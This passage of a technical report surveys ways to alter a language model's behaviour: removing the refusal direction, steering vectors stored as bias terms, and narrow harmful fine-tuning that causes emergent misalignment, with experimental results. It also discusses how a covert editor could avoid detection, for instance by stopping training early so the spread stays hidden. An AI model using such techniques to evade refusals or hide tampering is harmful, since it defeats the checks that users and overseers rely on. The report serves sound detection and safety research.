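Arditi and colleagues warn that their "refusal direction" might represent something like harm or danger. If so, removing it could leave a model unable to tell that a request is harmful. But some evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

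Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral and refusal directions through the training of OLMo 3, whose developers release intermediate versions. Three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, before the model was trained to act as an assistant. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, so most of it formed after pretraining. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero, while the moral judgement scores of the two versions differed by only 0.02 (0.73 and 0.75).

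The angle between the directions for refusing and for judging something wrong also suggests that the two decisions are separate, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. The directions have a cosine of 0.10 at the token where OLMo 3 settles on a reply, but activations there vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, where even random directions typically overlap by about 0.26. In a more persuasive causal test, Reblitz-Richardson swapped progressively more of the moral component of the activations between matched requests, using 42 pairs. The effect on moral judgement grew as more was swapped, while the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction.

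This may not hold for every model. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, so removing it might disturb more of the model's moral judgement than it did in OLMo. The result for Qwen was unclear.

### Does removing refusal change a model's values?

If moral judgement survives, the edit has cut the connection between recognising harm and declining to help. An office assistant with this edit would write fake customer reviews on request, and might still call them deceptive if someone asked. It would not start favouring one company's printers, as it might if its priorities had changed. In that case, the fact that removing refusal does little collateral damage is weak evidence about how much damage changing a priority would do.

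On the opposing reading, safety depends on conduct. A fake review misleads customers even if the assistant that wrote it can explain why fake reviews are wrong. This report also defines values in terms of behaviour, and a model that recognises fraud and helps anyway makes different choices from one that declines. On this reading, people can already change a model's values easily and with little damage to its abilities. Anyone can detect the edit by making a harmful request, because the intended change is itself visible in the response.

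Varying the stakes, as Ji did with promises, would help decide between these readings. A model that gave less weight to avoiding harm should help with minor wrongs but still refuse the gravest. The projection removes the signal along $r$ however serious the request, so a model that depended entirely on $r$ would refuse neither. That change in conduct would be dangerous, but it would look more like a disabled refusal mechanism than a change in the model's priorities.

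## Steering vectors and their conversion into weight changes

Removing a direction takes away a behaviour, while adding a steering vector can push a model towards almost any trait that an editor can illustrate with examples, including some closer to values, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. The editor adds the vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. But the editor can often convert the vector into a weight edit, and researchers have tested how steering vectors affect other behaviour more widely than they have for direct edits to values.

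### From paired examples to a bias term

A common recipe is contrastive activation addition. To make the office assistant favour the company, an editor would write questions with two possible answers, one recommending the company's printer and one recommending the best value. The editor runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and records the activation at that letter in some layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference:

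$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(p_i, y_i^{+}) - h_\ell(p_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y_i^{-}$ is the answer that doesn't. When the model runs, the editor replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$ at every token. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait.

Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur. If two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), $v$ is (2, 0). But if the answers favouring the company are also more flattering every time, both pairs might give (2, 1), and $v$ will push the assistant towards flattery as well.

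Many network layers end by adding a fixed vector, called a bias, to their output. If the last step of a layer computes $Wx + b$, steering at that point gives

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

Replacing the bias $b$ with $b + \alpha v$ produces exactly the same activations as adding $\alpha v$ while the model runs. A bias is a stored parameter, so this is a weight edit. Llama models have no bias at that point, so the editor would have to add one, and anyone who checked the file's structure could notice it. The equivalence fails if the editor wants to steer only some tokens or prompts, because a bias applies to every token of every prompt.

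This edit is much less selective than ROME's because it changes the layer's output by $\alpha v$ whatever the user asks about.

### More strength, more damage

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 towards refusing harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. The last column averages the model's scores on common-sense, mathematics and programming questions.

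| Strength $\alpha$ | Harmful requests refused (%) | Ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| 0.5 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| 2.0 | 57.7 | 23.0 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 increased refusal by 12 points and lowered ability by less than 4. Going from 1 to 1.5 added only half a point of refusal and lowered ability by another 10 points. At 2, the model refused less often than it did without steering. This is probably because later layers respond roughly in proportion to a small added vector, while a large one produces activations unlike any they handled in training. Pushing a trait as far as possible will therefore do obvious damage, but a moderate change may not.

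### What else moves

Ability tests cover only part of what might change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods. Three of the methods add a vector, and two erase a direction or reset it to a typical value. The researchers had five goals: less refusal, less contradiction of supplied text, fewer invented facts, less explicit prejudice and less implicit prejudice. They then tested each steered model on other behaviour, drawing on 18 datasets in all, and summarised the unintended changes as

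$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target area and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Because of the squaring, one change of ten points counts as much as a hundred changes of one point.

The formula treats improvements and losses alike, so Siu and colleagues also separated them. Of 990 changes outside the target area, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were much larger than the beneficial ones and made up 84.3 per cent of the squared total. This count leaves out political opinions, for which neither direction is plainly harmful.

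The next table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. "Social behaviour" covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong conversations.

| What changed | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Factual honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
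| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Reasoning barely changed, while social behaviour and moral judgement changed most. This is consistent with values being entangled with one another but hardly at all with abilities. However, the selection of vectors exaggerates the contrast. The researchers discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount, and without this filter entanglement often more than doubled. The models also had to answer the reasoning questions in a single token, so the tests could not show damage to longer chains of reasoning. GPT-4o judged the social behaviour, and its agreement with human judges on this is only fairly good.

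The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political opinions up to 28 points to the left and Llama's up to 25 points to the right. The experiment closest to a value edit steered models towards better answers to moral dilemmas. Llama's score rose by as much as 21.2 points, but two of the methods also made Llama more prejudiced and led it to invent more facts. Qwen's score hardly changed.

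Siu and colleagues did not test weight edits, but two of their methods add vectors at every token, so bias terms could reproduce them exactly. A third method performs the same erasure as the weight projection that removes refusal.

### Traits that interfere with refusal

A steering vector for one trait can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as self-awareness and openness, on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The harmful requests were either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence. In one case, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen answered 4 per cent of harmful requests without steering, 42 per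 cent when steered towards self-awareness, and 80 per cent with both steering and a jailbreak. Across all the tests, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others.

A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, for instance, made models safer. In the five larger models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction was a much better predictor, explaining 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in how the vector affected the set-sentence jailbreak. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, each 0.1 decrease in that cosine was associated with about 18 more successful attacks per hundred for each unit of $\alpha$. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

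Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, made them refuse many more, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. Someone who uses an assistant for routine work would soon notice if it began refusing ordinary requests, even without knowing which trait the editor had intended to produce.

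Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction before using it reduced the average disturbance by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has other directions that the vectors still affect, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

### Correcting the vector

By August 2026, two members of the same group had a better remedy. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove. For a unit vector $r$, the corrected steering vector is

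$$v^{*} = \left(v - r\,r^{\top}v\right)\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v - r\,r^{\top}v\rVert}$$

The fraction restores the original length. An optimiser searches for the $r$ that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, subject to two limits. The model's output on prompts about the trait must stay close to what the original vector produces, and it must not refuse harmless requests more often than the unsteered model does.

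The researchers corrected vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at $\alpha = 1$, averaged over the three traits and seven attack conditions.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
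| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The correction removed all of the added risk on both Qwen models and about 93 per cent of it on Llama. It also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation. An AI judge scored how strongly the models' answers showed each trait. By these scores, the corrected vectors had on average 104.9 per cent of their original effect on the smaller Qwen and 112.6 per cent on Llama. On the larger Qwen they had 87.6 per cent overall and about 75 per cent when steering towards the traits. Refusals of borderline but harmless questions were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

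Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost is largely separable from the intended effect. This may be a little too strong. On the Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than with no steering, so the correction must have done more than remove a harmful component. Removing one component can add another. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) and refusal lies along (0, 1), so that $v$ does not affect refusal. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), which pushes towards refusal. The objective rewards this, since extra refusal of harmful requests always improves the score. But this can't be the full explanation, because attacks also became less successful when the researchers reversed the sign of $\alpha$, which would reverse any such push.

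The researchers chose traits for being easy to steer, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. General ability scores differed little between the corrected and original vectors. The main tests did not cover sycophancy or moral judgement as side effects, although those were among the areas that changed most in SteeringSafety. The researchers also steered the models only at inference time, without changing the weights. But a corrected vector is still a constant, so it could be stored in a bias term as easily as the original.

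### Spreading the edit over many parts

Steer2Edit uses the steering vector to decide which parts of the network to edit, and by how much. The parts are single attention heads and single neurons in the perceptrons. A part with output matrix $W_i$ gets the rank-one edit

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top}\hat v_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v_i\rVert}$$

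where $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\lambda_i\hat v_i(\hat k_i\cdot x)$, and $\hat k_i\cdot x$ is proportional to what the part already contributes along $\hat v_i$. The edit therefore multiplies that contribution by $1 + \lambda_i/\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v_i\rVert$ and leaves the rest of the part's output alone. If $\lambda_i = -\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v_i\rVert$, the contribution disappears, and the edit becomes the same projection that removes refusal. Unlike a bias, it adds nothing when the part is contributing nothing along $\hat v_i$.

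The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on $g_i$, the cosine between the steering vector and the part's output for its average input:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\beta,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

The editor chooses $\rho$, which limits the overall size of the edit, and $\beta$, which controls how many parts the edit leaves unchanged. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a part with $g_i = 0.3$ gets a strength of 0.5, one with $g_i = -0.4$ gets −1, and one with $g_i = 0.15$ is left unchanged.

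Leaving parts out was essential. When Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in an edit meant to make Llama 3 more truthful, the model scored zero on all three ability tests. It also got the best truthfulness score, 57.95 per cent compared with 53.06 per cent for the normal edit, so a higher score on that test is weak evidence that a model is more truthful.

The comparison on refusal is more informative because two of the methods reached almost the same strength. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the same kinds of test as before. AUSteer and ITI steer selected units or attention heads while the model runs, and the table shows each at the setting that gave the most refusal.

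| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| ITI | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| AUSteer | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

At nearly equal refusal, Steer2Edit reduced ability by 7.5 points and AUSteer by 19.5. But the two methods also select different parts of the network, so this comparison doesn't establish that editing weights in itself does less damage. AlphaEdit may have failed because protecting ordinary text also blocks a broad change in behaviour, but Sun and colleagues applied it to only one layer, which may be enough to explain the failure.

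Steer2Edit also caused fewer false refusals than ordinary steering, relative to how much it increased refusal of harmful requests. The unedited model refused 60.1 per cent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the edited model refused 66.4 per cent. Ordinary steering that raised refusal of harmful requests to only 80.1 per cent raised false refusals to 76.0 per cent.

### Subtracting two fine-tunes

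Contrastive weight arithmetic applies the idea of paired examples to the weights themselves. The editor fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another copy to show its opposite. If training changes the weights by $\Delta^{+}$ in the first copy and $\Delta^{-}$ in the second, the edited weights are

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\left(\Delta^{+} - \Delta^{-}\right)$$

For the office assistant, one copy would learn from replies that favour the company's printers and the other from replies to the same questions that favour rivals. Both copies would also pick up the length and tone of the examples and a habit of talking about printers. If $c$ is this shared change and $s$ is the part that has opposite signs in the two copies, then $\Delta^{+} = c + s$ and $\Delta^{-} = c - s$, and the subtraction leaves $2s$. The method requires two training runs, but the editor can then vary $\alpha$ without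 training again. Because the edit changes whole matrices, its effect can depend on the input in ways that a bias cannot match.

In practice, this algebra holds only approximately, because the two copies also differ by chance and a large change in weights does not have a proportional effect on behaviour. As with steering vectors, the subtraction also fails to remove any unwanted difference that is consistent across all the examples.

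Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show how hard such a difference can be to avoid. They trained all the weights of two models on a small set of refusals, without training an opposite copy to subtract. The models refused more harmful requests, but they often began refusing harmless ones too, and their ability scores dropped, especially Mistral's. Subtracting an opposite copy might not have fixed this. If that copy had learned to comply with everything, the difference between the two would have included refusing everything, and the edit would have strengthened that behavior. To prevent this, the editor would need to include harmless requests with normal answers in both sets of examples.

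### Does the damage come from the behaviour or the vector?

If side effects were inherent to a behaviour, two vectors that produced it equally strongly should do similar damage. Sun and colleagues came close to testing this. Their truthfulness vector for Llama 3 relied on one AI model's labels for 408 answers, and a second AI model agreed with 342 of those labels. The original vector raised the truthfulness score from 40.3 to 53.1 per cent but lowered average ability from 65.8 to 62.7. A vector based on the second model's labels raised truthfulness to 50.6 per cent, with average ability at 66.3. Changing the labels on a sixth of the examples had removed the loss of ability, though it slightly weakened the effect on truthfulness. Siu and colleagues found something similar when they used two methods to stop Llama inventing facts. One method also made it contradict supplied text less often,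 while the other made it do so more often.

The collateral damage also depends on the model. Steer2Edit raised refusal of harmful requests to about 97 per cent in the largest Llama 2 and 98 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also handles images. Llama's score in school mathematics fell from 48.3 to 26.9 per cent, which anyone who relied on it for arithmetic would notice, while Qwen's fell only from 86.1 to 85.0 per cent.

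Even careful optimisation does not fully separate a steering vector's effect on the target trait from its effects on safety and refusals. When Li and Kasneci let the corrected power-seeking vector for the larger Qwen depart further from the original, attack success went from 2.7 points below the unsteered level to 4.0 points below it. But the vector's effect on power-seeking fell from 1.52 to 0.65 on the judge's ten-point scale, compared with 1.64 for the original vector. The further gain in safety required a weaker effect on the trait. Corrigibility on Llama showed a similar limit. Removing the constraint on false refusals lowered attack success by little more than another point and raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.2 points.

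These side effects are small compared with those that a better vector removed, so most of the damage to refusal and ability seems to come from imprecise vectors. The evidence for this is weaker for the side effects closest to values, because none of these experiments tried to optimise them away. An editor could also hold sycophancy or moral judgement fixed, but would have to think of doing so. Someone who tuned a vector to favour the company's printers, and checked only refusal and arithmetic, might also have made the assistant more flattering without knowing it.

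## Harmful fine-tuning: when a narrow change spreads and when it does not

The best evidence for the self-revealing claim comes from fine-tuning, where the editor supplies only examples and the training algorithm determines which weights to change. In 2025, Jan Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks. In every example, the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This is called emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

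An editor who wanted only insecure code would count all of this as collateral damage, and a user would almost certainly notice it. But it did not happen in every reply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the group had selected, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment.

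The experiment also had two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, neither made the model broadly misaligned, so neither fine-tuning nor vulnerable code seemed to be enough on its own.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

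### How the change reaches unrelated answers

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the example answers more probable. For a request $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_t$, it reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the simplest version, each step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of $L$. Suppose $M$ measures some other behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers a malicious answer to "I feel bored". One step changes it by about

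$$\Delta M \approx -\eta\,\nabla M\cdot\nabla L$$

The loss has no term for questions outside the training set, so training does not penalize changes in the model's answers to them. How far $M$ moves depends on the overlap between two gradients, much as the side effects of a rank-one edit depend on the overlap between two keys.

Nadaf measured this kind of overlap in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 before any training. The first step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.019 with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely, thousands of times the overlap of a random direction. But a first step on harmless chat had a slightly larger cosine, 0.023, so most of this overlap is unrelated to harm. Comparing identical code under two framings is more informative. The unrequested version pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version on 69 per cent of the test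 prompts, but the average difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared.

A very simple change to the weights can produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, produced it with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. In the same work, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect with a rank-one adapter.

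Like a ROME edit, such an adapter adds $u(v\cdot x)$ to a layer's output. But training can produce a $v$ that overlaps with the layer's inputs in almost any conversation, instead of only those about one subject. The adapter would then push nearly every answer along $u$, like a steering vector stored in a bias. Low rank therefore limits how many directions an edit can push in, but not how many situations it affects.

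### Three explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. A model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write sabotaged code, so strengthening that character reduces the loss during fine-tuning, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

To look for such characters, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They then compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, and they called it the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment.

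Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, whereas harmful fine-tuning made at most 35 per cent of answers misaligned in any of the four. Random features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried them. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

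Nadaf tested whether training depends on the persona. He ran the same answers through the original Qwen model twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and used the differences in activations to define a small subspace. Harmful fine-tuning normally made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 per cent.

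However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. If giving reckless advice on one subject is part of the same disposition, an editor can't block the disposition and keep the advice. That would support the self-revealing claim, but both results come from the same alignment scores, so the second is not independent confirmation.

Another explanation is that the spread depends on what the examples imply about their author's intent. A programmer who quietly inserts vulnerabilities is probably malicious, while one who supplies them for a class is not. The original educational control fits this explanation, but later results make that control look less convincing. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data was misaligned when the test prompt also mentioned educational purposes. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on educational code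 gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on unrequested insecure code, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Intent might still determine which persona training strengthens, so the two explanations are compatible.

A third group of explanations concerns the training process. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Another possibility is that "be harmful" is easier to learn than "be harmful only about code". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training reached the general solution more easily than the narrow one.

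### Most open models did not show it

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran the largest test so far of how often a narrow harmful change spreads to other behavior. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and collected over a million responses.

One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code, and this was repeated with a second random seed for nearly all the open models. Each copy then completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times. For example, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10. Subtracting the insecure-code copy's average from the secure-code copy's gives the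 effect of the insecure content, excluding any harm from fine-tuning on code itself.

The effect replicated in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model scored 26.9 per cent on a test of deception and 63.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, compared with 50.0 and 83.0 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. Yet it still refused 98.1 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 99.0 per cent for the control. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong change on the same refusal test. These models give harmful answers to innocent questions, so testing only refusals would probably miss the problem.

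Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, had a significant gap on both seeds. Three others had a significant gap on one seed. The table shows these five models, and its last two columns give the share of the coding task that the model had learned at the last checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that had no significant gap.

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Task learned, first seed (%) | Task learned, second seed (%) |
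|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 96.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 100.0 |

At that checkpoint, the models in the seven affected runs had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task. Five of the seven runs could stop with at least 90 per cent learned and no significant gap. An editor could therefore often stop training early and get most of the narrow behaviour without the spread that would reveal the edit.

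GPT-4o's fine-tuning service does not release checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance, and the gap shrank by about three-quarters.

### "No significant gap" can still be a gap

A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference between the two copies gave a p-value of 0.05 or more. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the true difference were zero. When scores vary a lot, a real difference can easily give a p-value above 0.05. In the table, for example, the gap of 1.34 points in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not significant, but the smaller gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was. A "safe" checkpoint could therefore be more than a point worse than its control on a ten-point scale. Showing that a checkpoint was safe would require a confidence interval around zero narrow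 enough to rule out any gap that matters.

They ran a harder test on two models, using system prompts that, for instance, told the model to be malicious. In Qwen3-235B, stopping early had mostly hidden the misalignment. With the prompts that mentioned malice, evil or insecure code, the early-stopped copy gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained copy and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure-code copy. Stopping early worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped copy was misaligned 45 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the fully trained copy and 36 per cent for the secure-code copy.

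Whether early stopping works also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned. On average this happened after 38.6 per cent of the learning, measured by training loss, and no model could reach 90 per cent without becoming misaligned. The result is less surprising because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which models learn about directly from the medical examples. The result also helps explain why Vetter and colleagues, who used medical, legal and security advice, saw the effect in all four of their much smaller models.

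### Size and starting alignment

Across the 13 models, the gap grew with the number of parameters after both code training ($r = 0.67$) and medical-advice training ($r = 0.90$). Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment during insecure-code training ($r = -0.60$). The assistants that most people use are large and carefully aligned. If these patterns hold, harmful fine-tuning would be more dangerous but also easier to notice in those assistants than in the small open models that researchers usually study.

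Neither correlation is reliable. The first depends heavily on a few models of around 200 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate from outside OpenAI. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size in eight models, though none had more than 70 billion parameters.

The second correlation was between a model's starting alignment and how far its alignment fell after insecure-code training. Starting alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure and secure code ($r = -0.15$), so well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning. If so, a fall in alignment is a less reliable warning sign in these models, because harmless fine-tuning could also cause it.

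### Can an editor avoid the spread?

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a way to teach the narrow task with less broad damage. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or went up and down in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better and was also better aligned on other questions. The few differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more test answers, as random noise would.

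In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with several models and datasets, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn to write insecure code first and become misaligned later. But financial advice is much closer than code to the questions in the alignment tests, so the difference may have the same explanation as the medical result. The two groups also measured learning differently, and a model's loss can keep falling after it already writes insecure code almost every time. Zhang and colleagues point out that all their schedules may have led to the same solution, so a different kind of training could still find a narrower one.

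Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that whether misalignment spreads depends more on the type of request than on its subject. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and trained a model on harmful answers for one combination at a time. The misalignment usually spread most to the same task on other subjects. It also spread readily between advising and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Misalignment had little chance to appear on some prompts, such as a request to summarise a passage about mathematics, because few harmful answers would make sense.

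This suggests a better way to test the office assistant than asking random questions. If someone trained it on biased printer recommendations, an observer would learn more by asking it to recommend chairs or software than by asking it to summarize a printer's manual.

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training examples do not look suspicious. In another of Askin and colleagues' experiments, a student model became misaligned although it wrote its own answers to harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher model only scored how probable each word was.

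The effects of training a model to stop refusing can spread in a similar way. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained small Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or a category they called safety. Refusals also fell in some of the other areas they tracked, such as bias, and fell further when the target was safety rather than cybersecurity. Areas that the model represented similarly in its early layers were more likely to be affected together.

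An editor can largely prevent this spread. When Mushtaq and colleagues added a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training data, refusals there mostly recovered, while refusals in the targeted area stayed lower than before. To choose these examples, the editor must know where the spread will appear. An editor with a reference copy can find out by making a trial edit without the added examples, testing which areas change, and then protecting those areas in the final edit.

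### Repairing a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code. Askin and colleagues found that clean examples of almost any task worked, even when a different task had caused the misalignment.

Some of this recovery may be due to differences in answer length. Rao and colleagues first saw a misaligned model recover after 40 examples of safe financial advice and then stay aligned through a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

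In one exploratory experiment, a researcher looked for a small set of components that could repair a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researcher ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and copied the outputs of 17 of the original's 784 attention heads into the fine-tuned model. On 36 medical questions, the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 27, close to the original's 30. Removing a single direction produced only 10. The safe behaviour had apparently survived in the rest of the network but been overridden by the new behaviour, much as old facts survive a ROME edit. But this repair needs the original model and leaves the weights unchanged. Because the questions were all medical, the result provides little evidence about repairing broad misalignment.

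Nadaf had less success with permanent repairs. All three attempts to edit the persona out of a misaligned model's weights failed. After one of them, adding the persona back at the usual starting dose still brought the misalignment back. All three edits used the same method to translate the persona into weight changes, so a different method might work.

### How much the absence of spread tells an observer

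If misalignment has spread, an observer can detect it with few samples. When 20 per cent of answers are misaligned, 14 independent answers give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and at 6 per cent it takes 49. False alarms should be rare, at least on the eight standard questions, because Vetter and colleagues' control models, trained on good advice, gave misaligned answers at most 0.42 per cent of the time. If a model recommends robbing a bank, something almost certainly went wrong in its training, but a careless developer with bad data could cause that as easily as a saboteur.

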